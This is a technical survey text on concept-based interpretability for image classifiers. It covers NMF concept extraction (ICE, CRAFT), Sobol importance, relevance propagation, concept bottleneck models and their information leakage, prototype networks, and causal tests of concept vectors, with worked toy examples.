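ICE starts with images of one class and usually works on the last convolutional layer. It doesn't cut the images up. Each position in the layer's grid supplies one vector, with an entry for every channel, so 100 photographs in a ResNet-50 give 4,900 vectors of length 2,048. These vectors are the rows of a matrix A. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) looks for two smaller matrices, U and V, that minimise

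‖A − UV‖, with no negative entries in U or V

The bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared differences. V is the concept dictionary, and each of its rows is a concept vector. Each row of U holds the coefficients for one position, which measure how much of each concept is present there. With ten concepts, a position has ten coefficients instead of 2,048 activations. The residual, A − UV, is the part of the activations that the concepts leave out.

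In non-negative matrix factorisation, concepts can't cancel each other out, so they tend to correspond to parts. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had already used this method in 2018 to group activations for display.

For a new image, ICE keeps the dictionary fixed and computes only the coefficients. The coefficients of one concept, laid out on the grid, are that concept's heat map. Its contribution to the logit follows from the network's last two steps, averaging and weighting. If ū₁ is the average coefficient of concept 1 over all positions, v₁ its vector and w the label's list of weights, then

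S = ū₁(v₁ · w) + ū₂(v₂ · w) + … + the residual's share + b

One unit of the concept adds the dot product v₁ · w to the logit for every image. In earlier layers this effect is not constant, so ICE approximates the weights by averaging the gradient along the concept vector over many images.

For the toy classifier, take a dictionary with the vectors (1, 0, 0) for the wheel, (0, 1, 0) for the lettering and (1, 0, 2) for the road:

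| Region | Activations | Wheel | Lettering | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | (4, 0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lettering | (0, 4, 0) | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Road | (2, 0, 4) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Sky | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average coefficient | | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Logit per unit | | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Contribution | | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The contributions add up to 8, the "police van" logit. The wheel and the road, which looked the same in the class activation map, now each have their own map and contribution.

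This dictionary was picked by hand, and the factorisation might not find it. The channels (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) also reproduce every activation exactly without negative numbers. With that dictionary, the road becomes 2 units of channel 1 plus 4 units of channel 3, and the contributions become 3, 4 and 1, which is the plain split by channel. Both dictionaries give zero error, so the objective doesn't favour either, and a perfect reconstruction doesn't prove that the parts are the right ones.

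In Zhang and colleagues' region-matching experiment, people matched NMF concepts correctly 74%, 63% and 81% of the time, against 66%, 45% and 79% for k-means clusters. Only the middle difference, on Inception-V3, was statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues also tried principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the directions along which the activations vary most. PCA preserved the classifier's predictions best, but people matched its concepts correctly only 38%, 40% and 57% of the time. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, participants were most confident with PCA's concepts, rating their confidence at 78%, although they got most of the answers wrong.

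### Crops and sub-concepts in CRAFT

CRAFT, the method that traced the astronaut's "shovel" label to ski pants, combines factorisation with ACE's idea of looking at pieces of images. The name stands for Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization. Fel and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Collect the images that the classifier assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong, since the aim is to explain the classifier and not the labels.
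2. Take random rectangular crops and enlarge them to the input size. No grey filling is necessary, and many networks have seen crops in training.
3. Run the crops through the network up to a late layer and average each channel over all positions, which gives one vector per crop.
4. Factorise these vectors with NMF to get the dictionary and the coefficients.
5. If a concept is hard to understand, take the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for it and factorise their activations at an earlier layer.

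Step 5 addresses the difficulty of choosing a layer. Layers near the output tend to merge everything that belongs to the same class, so one concept found there may blend several things that an earlier layer represents separately.

Fel and colleagues tested the recursion on 36 machine learning experts and 37 other people. In the odd-one-out task, moving from concepts to sub-concepts raised accuracy from 70% to 75% for the experts, which could be chance, and from 61% to 67% for the others. When asked whether a crop fitted better with the sub-concept or its parent, about three quarters of each group chose the sub-concept. These results show that the sub-concepts look more uniform, but not whether the classifier treats them as separate.

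The CRAFT paper also criticises ICE for treating grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different concepts. That doesn't follow from ICE's formula, which uses a single dictionary for all positions. Two patches of grass with the same activations get the same coefficients. Their coefficients would differ only if the network represented the patches differently.

### Importance from Sobol indices

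TCAV scores gave the toy classifier's wheel, lettering and road a 1 each. CRAFT instead borrows a measure from sensitivity analysis, the study of how uncertain inputs affect a calculation. It multiplies each concept's coefficients by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, runs the rest of the network and records the output Y. The total Sobol index of concept *i* is

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all multipliers except *i*)] ÷ Var(Y)

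The numerator is the variance of the output when only the multiplier of concept *i* varies and the others stay fixed, averaged over many settings of the others. A concept that the classifier ignores scores 0.

With multipliers m₁, m₂ and m₃, the toy logit is 2m₁ + 4m₂ + 2m₃. Each multiplier has a variance of 1/12, so the three terms have variances of 4/12, 16/12 and 4/12, and the indices are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The lettering supplies half the logit but two thirds of the variance, because a term's variance grows with the square of its coefficient. Squaring also removes the sign, so a concept that lowered the logit by 2 would also score 1/6. The index therefore measures how strongly a concept affects the logit, but not in which direction.

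Unlike a gradient, the index also captures interactions between concepts. If the output were m₁ × m₂, so that the classifier needed both concepts, each would score 4/7, and their sum would exceed 1 because of the interaction. Fel and colleagues removed concepts from the activations of more than 100,000 images in order of importance, and the output fell faster with the Sobol ranking than with the TCAV ranking.

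### A heat map for each concept

CRAFT averages activations over positions before factorising them, so its coefficients apply to a whole crop or image. To locate a concept, it calculates how changing each pixel would change the concept's coefficient. The step from pixels to activations has an ordinary gradient, but the step from activations to coefficients is harder to differentiate because a solver has to search for the non-negative coefficients that best reproduce the activations.

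Implicit differentiation avoids tracing every step of that search. At the solution, the coefficients u and the activations a satisfy a set of equations, F(u, a) = 0. If the activations change slightly, the coefficients must change so that the equations still hold, which gives

∂u/∂a = −(∂F/∂u)⁻¹ ∂F/∂a

For the toy classifier, with averages a₁, a₂ and a₃, the solution gives the road a coefficient of a₃ ÷ 2, the wheel a₁ − a₃ ÷ 2, and the lettering a₂, as long as none of these is negative. Raising a₃ by 0.1 raises the road's coefficient by 0.05 and lowers the wheel's by the same amount. A pixel that activates channel 3 is therefore evidence for road and against wheel, which a map of channel 1 alone could not show.

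Any heat map method can then explain a concept's coefficient instead of the class logit. For a picture of a chainsaw, Fel and colleagues used Grad-CAM to draw separate maps for what looked like the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. Each map shows where the network detected the concept, while the Sobol index estimates how much the concept matters to the class.

### Learning to predict the classifier

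The husky, leaf and fox tasks, in which ACE did worse than Grad-CAM, come from *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021). Its premise is that someone who understands a classifier can predict what it will do. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images, each with the classifier's label and an explanation, and then predicted the classifier's labels for seven new images without explanations. Participants never saw the correct labels. Because the new images came without explanations, a method could not score well by revealing the classifier's label. The utility score averages the three rounds and, as with ACE, a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

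The original study used three tasks to test heat maps on 1,150 people, and Fel and colleagues later tested CRAFT with the same procedure. In the first task, an InceptionV1 distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. In the second, a network separated the leaves of two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. The third used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, half of which a ResNet-50 had mislabelled. A control group saw maps of visually striking regions, computed without reference to the classifier.

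| Task | Control map | Best heat map | CRAFT, concepts only | CRAFT with concept maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 0.95 | 1.34 | 1.38 | 1.53 |
| Leaves | 1.02 | 1.13 | 1.12 | 1.15 |
| Foxes | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

By the last round of the husky task, people who had seen CRAFT's explanations predicted the classifier's output correctly 95.5% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those who had seen none. This is some of the best evidence that people can learn things about a classifier from concepts that they don't learn from heat maps. In the leaves task, the advantage over the best heat map was tiny.

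The fox result is a problem for the whole approach. Colin and colleagues had suggested that heat maps fail on the foxes because they highlight similar-looking regions in both species, so people also need to know what the classifier detects in those regions. CRAFT was designed to provide that information, but its users still did worse than people with no explanation. Either the lack of this information was not the main difficulty, or a concept such as "ear" is too coarse to distinguish one species' ears from the other's. Colin and colleagues also found that heat maps with better faithfulness scores were not more useful to people, and were perhaps slightly less so.

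### One dictionary problem

In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) showed that k-means, PCA and NMF all approximate the activations as a product UV of coefficients U and a dictionary V, and differ only in their constraints on U and V. The measurements below are for the last layer of a ResNet-50, averaged over ten ImageNet classes.

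| Method | Restriction | Relative error | Share of zero coefficients | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means (ACE) | One coefficient is 1, the rest are 0 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| PCA | Concept vectors are at right angles | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| NMF (ICE, CRAFT) | No negative numbers | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

Instability measures how much the concept vectors change when the method runs on different subsets of the images. PCA has the lowest error, as a classical theorem guarantees, but it uses every concept for every image, and its concepts change most between subsets. It can also miss something that hardly varies. If every photograph of a dog shows the head equally clearly, the head contributes little to the variance, so PCA may not give it a separate direction. NMF comes second in all three columns, and Fel and colleagues recommend it as the best compromise. All three methods have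 a relative error of more than half, so the concepts leave out much of the activations.

Sparse autoencoders fit the same scheme. A small network computes the coefficients, and only a few can be nonzero, which allows much larger dictionaries. Unlike CRAFT, sparse autoencoders don't require non-negative activations.

In the same framework, any heat map method can score the importance of concepts instead of pixels if one treats the coefficients as the input and the rest of the network as the classifier. The gradient alone is a poor measure of importance. In the toy classifier, it is 2 for the wheel, 4 for the lettering and 4 for the road, although the road contributes only half as much as the lettering. Multiplying each gradient by its coefficient gives 2, 4 and 2.

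Fel and colleagues prove that at the last layer, where the logit is a weighted sum, this product ranks concepts in the best possible order for tests that add or remove them one at a time. Integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE, which covers random parts of the input, do equally well. The proof takes the dictionary as given, so it does not show that the dictionary contains the right concepts.

Scores for individual images also show the different ways a classifier arrives at one label. For "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the images. In the images where a pile of round yellow objects mattered most, the classifier was right only 40% of the time. It mislabelled an orange as "lemon" because of the peel, and a cathedral roof because it was shaped like a lemon wedge.

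### Passing relevance back through chosen channels

Concept relevance propagation (CRP), by Achtibat and colleagues, does without a new dictionary and treats each channel as a concept. It extends an older method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with a label's logit and hands it back through the network layer by layer. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

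Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ ÷ zⱼ) Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the activation of input *i* times its weight to unit *j*, and zⱼ is the sum of these products over all inputs of *j*. In the simplified car circuit, the car unit received 3 from the window unit and 4 from the wheel unit. If the car unit has a relevance of 1.4, the window unit gets 0.6 and the wheel unit gets 0.8. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the logit.

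LRP mixes all these flows into one heat map. CRP sets the relevance of every channel in a layer to zero except the chosen one, and continues backwards from there. With only the wheel unit selected, the map shows which pixels account for its 0.8. This takes a single backward pass and no training.

Achtibat and colleagues infer what a channel represents from the images in which it had the highest relevance for a label, not the highest activation. In a VGG-16, several channels responded to a watermark on photographs of safes. The images with the highest activation suggested that these channels detected white strokes, and those with the highest relevance suggested, more specifically, strokes in written characters. Setting the 20 most relevant of these channels to zero lowered the network's confidence, but the network still recognised the safe. One of the channels was also relevant to watermarked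 pictures of whistles, mops and can openers, and to a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web. Deleting it would therefore harm predictions that use it legitimately.

CRP also helps show how the classifier uses the woodpecker's red stripe. The most relevant examples for one channel were all red, which suggests that the channel responds to colour rather than shape. The most relevant feature overall was the dotted plumage rather than anything on the head.

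Achtibat and colleagues compared CRP with four kinds of heat map in a study with 25 people per group. Participants had to decide whether a black border around an image had influenced the classifier.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP | 89% | 73% |
| Grad-CAM | 75% | 53% |
| Integrated gradients | 54% | 50% |

People who saw integrated gradients were the most confident, and those who saw CRP found their explanations the least clear. Participants also knew in advance to look for the border, which made the task easier than discovering an unknown flaw.

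CRP does not separate concepts that share a channel. In the toy classifier, conditioning on channel 1 gives a single map, with a relevance of 2 for the wheel and 1 for the road. Achtibat and colleagues recognise that several channels may share a concept, but warn against merging channels just because they respond alike. In another VGG-16, four channels all responded to buttons, but those for round buttons counted in favour of "remote control" and against "laptop", while one for keyboard layouts did the reverse.

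### Concepts with more than one direction

A single direction may be too narrow for a concept that varies. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Bluecher and Strodthoff, 2023) instead represents a concept by a subspace, meaning several directions and all their combinations. It clusters the activation vectors and then finds the main directions within each cluster. It produces one map showing where a concept is strongly present and another showing how much the concept supports the label.

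Suppose tyres activate channel 1 of the toy classifier and shiny spokes activate channel 3. The concept "wheel" would be the plane that contains (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and any mixture of tyre and spokes would count as a wheel. But the road vector, (1, 0, 2), also lies in this plane. A more flexible concept captures more of the variation among wheels, but it is also more likely to include things that aren't wheels.

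People find these concepts hard to recognise. HU-MCD (human-understandable MCD), a 2025 extension, tries to fix this by building the subspaces from segments that a general-purpose segmentation model cuts out.

### Concept heat maps in 2026

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026), the most recent method, returns to named concepts. A language model lists visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill, and a segmentation model detects them in the photographs. ConEx keeps an attribute if it appears in at least 15% of the class's images and meets a minimum for how well it covers the object, which left 3,602 concepts for ImageNet. Each concept's vector is the average activation of 100 segments that show the attribute minus the average of 100 that show others. ConEx masks everything outside the segment in every layer of the network, to avoid the problem of grey filling.

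For each concept in a new image, ConEx multiplies a map of where the activations match the concept by a map of LRP relevance for the label, so a region scores highly only if it is high in both maps. ConEx then covers each concept's region, measures the drop in the label's probability, and uses the drops as weights to combine the concepts' maps.

On ImageNet, a ResNet-50's average confidence was 59.1 when pixels were revealed in the order of ConEx's scores, compared with 58.0 for the best rival heat map and 54.8 for Grad-CAM. ConEx's lead over the best rival was small in this test but larger in a study where 58 people matched highlighted regions to one of five concepts. They were right 72% of the time with ConEx, 58% with ACE and 34% with MCD.

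ConEx produces these maps only for convolutional networks. In a vision transformer, attention mixes information between patches, so a patch's activations may not represent what is in that patch. For transformers, Elisha and colleagues provide concept vectors and explanations of whole classes.

They also regard it as a strength that ConEx leaves out spurious background cues, but this may be a weakness for someone who wants to know what a classifier relies on. A language model asked to describe a police van is unlikely to mention asphalt, and asphalt would do badly on the test of whether a concept covers the object. If the classifier did depend on the road, ConEx would probably explain its decision with parts of the van, whereas factorising the activations could at least find the road.

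## Classifiers built to decide through named concepts, 2019 to 2026

The methods described so far all start from a trained classifier, which may not represent "wheel" in any form that people would recognise. The alternative is to build a classifier that first scores a list of named concepts and then computes the label from those scores alone. If the list includes wheels and lettering but not the road, the road should not affect the label, but researchers soon found that the scores can still carry information about things that are not on the list.

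### Concept bottleneck models

Systems for recognising faces and animals used this design around 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the design with modern networks. The model has the familiar form *g*(*h*(*x*)), but the layer between *h* and *g* has one unit per concept, and training pushes each unit towards the value that people gave that concept. Only the training images need to be annotated with concepts.

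Write *c* for an image's true concept values, *y* for its true label, K for the penalty on wrong concept scores and L for the penalty on wrong labels. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the model:

- Independent training minimises K(*h*(*x*), *c*) to obtain *h*, and L(*g*(*c*), *y*) to obtain *g*, so *g* learns from the true concepts.
- Sequential training obtains *h* in the same way, then minimises L(*g*(*h*(*x*)), *y*) with *h* fixed, so *g* learns from the predicted concepts.
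- Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise L(*g*(*h*(*x*)), *y*) + λK(*h*(*x*), *c*).

The number λ sets how much the concepts count. At zero they drop out, which leaves ordinary training.

The team tested the models on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour, and on 36,369 knee X-rays. The X-ray task was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten signs, such as bone spurs.

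| Training | Accuracy on bird species | Accuracy on bird concepts | Error on X-ray grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 96.6% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 96.6% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 80.1% | 96.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 82.5% | 90.7% | 0.441 |

The X-ray error is the square root of the average squared error. The ordinary network has no concept units, so its concept accuracy comes from linear classifiers fitted to its activations afterwards. The joint model was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network on birds, but no bottleneck model did worse than the ordinary network on X-rays. X-rays are a favourable case because radiologists use the same ten signs to assign the grade, and few tasks have a list of concepts that nearly defines the label.

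Koh and colleagues also pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training and swapped the backgrounds for testing. Accuracy was 37% for the ordinary network and 50% to 52% for the bottleneck models. Several species share each attribute, so the attribute appears against many backgrounds, which makes the background less useful for predicting it. The background probably still had some effect, since the concept error was about 7% on these test images and 3% on the original photographs.

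### Correcting "has wheels"

Suppose a bottleneck model has three concepts and a linear last step, and classifies a photograph of a police van driving through a flood:

| Concept | Score | Weight for "police van" | Weight for "police boat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has wheels | 0.2 | 4 | −2 |
| Police lettering | 0.9 | 3 | 3 |
| Water | 0.8 | 0 | 2 |

The "police van" logit is 4 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.9 = 3.5. The "police boat" logit is −2 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.9, so the model chooses the wrong label. A person who notices the half-submerged wheels can set the first score to 1. The logits become 6.7 and 2.3, and the label changes to "police van" without retraining.

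Unlike a step along a concept vector, this intervention has an obvious size, because the score runs from 0 to 1.

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert's corrections by copying the true concept values from the annotations. On X-rays, correcting two of the ten signs reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On birds, they corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and needed to correct several groups for a large gain. These results are optimistic, because real experts make mistakes. Correction helped the independent models most, because their *g* was trained on true concepts. In one joint X-ray model, with λ reduced from 1 to 0.01, supplying the true concepts made the predictions slightly worse, so that model's *g* must have relied on something in the scores other than the concepts.

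### Leakage

Leakage means that a concept score carries information beyond the concept itself. Imagine a joint model with one concept, "has wheels", that outputs 0.7 for every van, 0.8 for every ambulance and 0.9 for every bus. All three scores correctly indicate wheels, but *g* can also recover the label from the exact value. Correcting a van's score from 0.7 to 1 would remove this label information and probably change the prediction to "bus".

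Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found this kind of effect by training X-ray models that each used only one of the ten signs. Predicting the grade from the true value of a single sign gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80. The joint models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, nearly as low as the 0.42 they reached with all ten signs, so their single score must have contained much more than the sign. Independent models had about the same errors as predictions from the true values, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that independent training might be the only reliable kind.

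Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that sequential training can leak too, even though *h* never sees the labels. They trained a model to tell odd digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", on images that contained no fours or fives. The true concept values were the same for every image, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. A concept's predicted probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between having the concept and not having it. A nine presumably looks more like a four than a zero does, and even a small difference in probability helps *g* to separate them.

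This changes what the weights in *g* mean. A large weight on the "bone spur" score may be due to the bone spur or to other information in the score.

### Predicting the colour of a hidden tail

A concept score can also be accurate while depending on the wrong part of the image. In heat maps by Margeloiu and colleagues, the score for "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, and the score for "leg colour" did not depend on the leg. They acknowledged that the heat maps might be wrong.

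In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) blacked out parts of birds in photographs to test whether each concept's score depended on the part it described. Hiding that part changed the score by 0.113 on average, and hiding an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In one example, the model still predicted the tail's colour when the tail was hidden. In photographs of everyday scenes, with concepts such as "bowl" and "spoon", the corresponding changes were 0.144 and 0.095.

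The bird annotations encourage networks to infer attributes without looking at the relevant part of the bird, because Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the attributes that most photographs of that species had. A network that recognises a crow by its head can then give the colour of its wings. Raman and colleagues also made artificial images in which each position held a triangle or a square, independently of the others. On these images, a plain bottleneck model mostly used the right region. Covering a shape changed the score for that shape by 0.50, while covering a different shape changed it by 0.05. But by searching for the worst possible change to the pixels outside a concept's region, the team could still move the concept's score in a small, seven-layer model across its whole range.

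A localisation loss could penalise concept scores that depend on pixels outside the concept's region, though someone would have to mark the regions. Raman and colleagues tried two less direct remedies: weight decay, which keeps the network's weights small, and training on manipulated images. Neither reduced the worst-case change below 0.6 without reducing accuracy. Training on more varied combinations of concepts did make the scores more stable across ordinary images.

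### Should a bottleneck leak?

The simplest remedy for leakage is to use hard concepts, rounding every score to 0 or 1 before *g* receives it. The van, the ambulance and the bus would then all score 1. But many yes-or-no scores together can still leak information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts, defined by random planes through the space of images, captured a surprising amount of information about digits.

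A less drastic option is to give *g* probabilities instead of unrestricted logits. Kůr and colleagues point out that the original sequential and joint bird models pass on logits, a less restrictive design than their name suggests. When Koh and colleagues switched a joint model to probabilities, corrections worked better, but accuracy before correction fell from 80.1% to 77.6%.

Concept embedding models give each concept more room instead of less. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, describe the mechanism. For each concept, the network computes two vectors from the image, *v*⁺ for "present" and *v*⁻ for "absent", and a probability *p*. It then passes on the mixture

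*p* *v*⁺ + (1 − *p*) *v*⁻

A person corrects the concept to "present" by replacing the mixture with *v*⁺. Both vectors depend on the image, so they can carry information beyond the concept, which remains after the correction. Training includes random corrections, which teach *g* to respond to them. The design therefore preserves leakage but is meant to make it compatible with correction. It does not solve the problem of location. On birds, Raman and colleagues measured a change of 0.035 when the correct part was covered and 0.034 when another part was covered.

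*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because real concept lists usually omit something the label depends on. An independent model with only 22 bird concepts identified 47.6% of birds correctly. A second model had 500 additional unnamed units, and its training also penalized wrong labels predicted after all its concept scores were replaced with the true values. It identified 73.3% of birds correctly, predicted the concepts about equally well, and responded better to corrections.

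To check whether *g* used the named concepts in the same way, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the two models' five largest weights for each species. On average, the models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two independent models trained from different random starting points. Without the extra penalty, they shared only 2.0.

This is good evidence that the named concepts play a similar role in both models. However, the additional 26 percentage points come from information that the 22 concepts do not describe. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list. That understates the difference, because every prediction of the independent model, even a wrong one, follows from its 22 scores. But the independent model is a poor classifier, and users who want the better one have to accept a partial explanation of its predictions.

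### Prototypes instead of names

Annotating 112 attributes takes a lot of work. ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) presented in *This Looks Like That*, needs only the labels, because it compares regions of a new image with example parts from the training images. For birds, it learns ten such prototypes per species. Each prototype is a vector with the same length as the activations at one position in a 7 by 7 grid. The model computes the squared distance *d*² from each prototype to each position and converts it into a similarity:

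s = log((*d*² + 1) ÷ (*d*² + ε))

where ε is a small constant. If ε is 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.2 and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.69. The model keeps each prototype's highest similarity over all positions, and a weighted sum of these gives the logit for each species. For one red-bellied woodpecker, the head matched a prototype with a similarity of 6.5 and the wing matched another with 4.4.

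During training, one penalty pulls some part of each photograph towards a prototype of its own species, and another pushes all parts away from the prototypes of other species. Training then replaces each prototype with the closest vector from a training photograph of the same species, so that people can look at the corresponding patch. A final step adjusts the weights. On birds, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary classifier across six networks, and it was more accurate on two of the six. On 196 models of car, the loss was at most 3 points.

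A prototype shows where the evidence is and which example it resembles, but the prototype has no name. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers in *This looks like what?* and noted that a match does not show whether the shape, colour or texture was similar. Some prototypes also represent background.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested such explanations on nearly 1,000 people. It compared ProtoPNet with a decision tree built from prototypes, Brendel and Bethge's classifier that scores small patches separately, and Grad-CAM. In the first task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and rated their confidence that the prediction was correct. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In the second, they saw explanations for four different predictions on the same image, without the label names, and had to pick the correct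 prediction. They succeeded only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

These figures pool several methods, so they do not measure ProtoPNet alone. For the two prototype methods, participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked, and their ratings often disagreed with the model's similarity scores. The model bases its decision on these scores, but a person looking at the patches may not be able to tell why they received high scores. Participants still preferred a model with explanations, and would give up the explanations only for an increase in accuracy of 6 to 11 percentage points.

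### Concept names from CLIP and language models

Models trained on images and text make it possible to use named concepts without annotating every image. A post-hoc bottleneck starts with a trained network and one vector per concept. The vectors can come from example images, as in TCAV, or, if the network is CLIP's image encoder, from CLIP's vectors for words. The dot product of the activations with a concept vector is the concept's score, and a new linear layer computes the label from these scores.

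A label-free bottleneck automates more of the work by using a language model to list concepts for each label and CLIP to measure how well each training image matches each concept's text. Training then produces units whose scores follow CLIP's, and a linear layer predicts the label from the units' scores.

These methods made bottleneck models practical at a larger scale. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 works, including two from 2020 and 50 from 2025. It separates concept semantics, the choice of concepts and their meanings, from concept grounding, the detection of those concepts in images. A language model can settle the semantics by suggesting "has wheels" for a police van, but the grounding may still be wrong if CLIP responds to the kind of photograph that usually contains wheels rather than to the wheels themselves.

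The toy classifier shows that the score for a named concept can include contributions from other objects. A post-hoc bottleneck with the vector (1, 0, 0) for "wheel" gives the image a wheel score of 1.5, the average of channel 1. The wheel contributes 1 and the road contributes 0.5. A photograph of the road alone would still score 0.5 for "wheel", and the road would affect the label through that score.

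In the covering test by Raman and colleagues, the label-free model's concept scores changed by 0.053 when they hid the part of the bird that the concept named and by 0.052 when they hid another part, so there is little evidence that a score named after the tail depends on the tail. The model still classified 74.6% of the birds correctly, compared with 67.1% for their plain bottleneck. A model can therefore have a useful-looking list of concepts and good accuracy even if its concept scores are poorly grounded in the image.

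According to Espinosa Zarlenga, post-hoc and label-free models tend to be less accurate than ordinary classifiers, which suggests that their concept lists omit information the label depends on. Some post-hoc models add a second path from the activations to the label to recover the lost accuracy, but information on that path bypasses the concepts. The text-based methods also need a model that covers the subject and concepts that people can describe in words, so they cannot be used for some specialised tasks.

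### From vegetables to onions

Hill and colleagues also reduce the annotation work, by asking people only for broad concepts and finding narrower ones automatically. Their procedure, concept splitting, starts with a trained concept embedding model. For a concept such as "contains vegetables", it collects the mixed vectors from all training images, splits them by whether the model predicts vegetables, and trains a sparse autoencoder on each group. Each entry in an autoencoder's dictionary becomes a possible sub-concept, such as "contains onions", and the images that activate it provide its training labels.

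A new hierarchical model learns both levels. It estimates the probability of the broad concept as

*p* = ½(*p*⁺ + 1 − *p*⁻)

where *p*⁺ is the probability of the most likely sub-concept that implies vegetables and *p*⁻ is that of the most likely sub-concept that implies their absence. If these are 0.9 and 0.3, the probability of vegetables is 0.8. A person can correct either "vegetables" or "onions". In tests that included computer-generated kitchens with exact concept labels, the hierarchical models had competitive accuracy and improved when the researchers corrected concepts at either level.

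Concept splitting works because the original vectors leak information beyond whether a concept is present. If the vector for "contains vegetables" recorded only whether vegetables were present, it would contain nothing to distinguish onions from carrots. The sub-concepts have no names, so people have to infer names from the training images that activate them most strongly.

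## Tests of whether a concept vector means what its name says, 2019 to 2026

A concept vector is named after the photographs collected for it. If those photographs share another feature, the vector may represent that too, and users will attribute that feature's effect to the named concept.

### Wheels photographed on roads

Most photographs of wheels also show a road. In the toy classifier, a wheel produces activations of (4, 0, 0) and a road produces (2, 0, 4). If every wheel photograph also shows a road, and the comparison images show neither, the difference between the two sets points along (6, 0, 4). This vector has a length of about 7.21, so the sensitivity of the "police van" logit along it is (2 × 6 + 1 × 4) ÷ 7.21, or 2.22. The sensitivity for the wheel alone is 2, so the choice of photographs changes the result even though the classifier is the same.

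The error can also produce an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose "police van" had the weights (0, 4, 1), so that a wheel made no difference to the logit. The sensitivity would be 0 along the correct wheel vector, but 4 ÷ 7.21, or 0.55, along the mixed vector in every image, which would give "wheel" the maximum TCAV score of 1.

A concept vector for "wheel" can partly detect roads, and testing it on held-out images may not reveal this, because the wheels in those images are on roads too. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) measured how much ordinary concept vectors depend on things that appear alongside the object, using a ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object from Broden. For "horse", they trained a linear classifier on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They then ran it on more images without horses until they had 50 that it wrongly labelled "horse". They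 trained a second classifier to separate these 50 from other images without horses, so none of its training images contained a horse. Across all the concepts, classifiers trained on these false positives detected the real object with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for classifiers trained on images of the object.

The team concludes that ordinary concept vectors rely heavily on things that merely accompany the concept. The experiment probably exaggerates this reliance, because the first classifier chose the images for the second, which would make the two somewhat similar whatever the first had learned.

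Their other main test, which doesn't have this weakness, replaced the background of each test image with a random scene that did not contain the concept. Average accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.55, where guessing gives 0.5. Cut-out objects on strange backgrounds look odd, which may explain part of the drop. But maps of the image regions that influenced each vector's result also suggest reliance on the background. The "car" vector often responded to wheels and stretches of road, and the "building" vector to the upper corners of the image, possibly because sky there indicates an outdoor scene.

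### Changing only the concept

The direct way to find out whether a wheel matters is to add or remove the wheel and leave everything else alone. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, turned this into a measure. Kim, who had introduced TCAV, was one of the team. For a concept C and a classifier with output f(I) for image I, the causal concept effect is

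CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

E is the average over images, and "do" means setting the concept to present or absent without changing anything else. This differs from comparing photographs that happen to have the concept with photographs that don't. If cars and bicycles usually appear together, a bicycle classifier will give higher scores to photographs with cars, even if editing out the cars wouldn't change the scores.

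Removing the wheel from the toy image lowers the logit from 8 to 6, an effect of 2. With the weights (0, 4, 1), the effect is 0. Neither result depends on how wheels were photographed.

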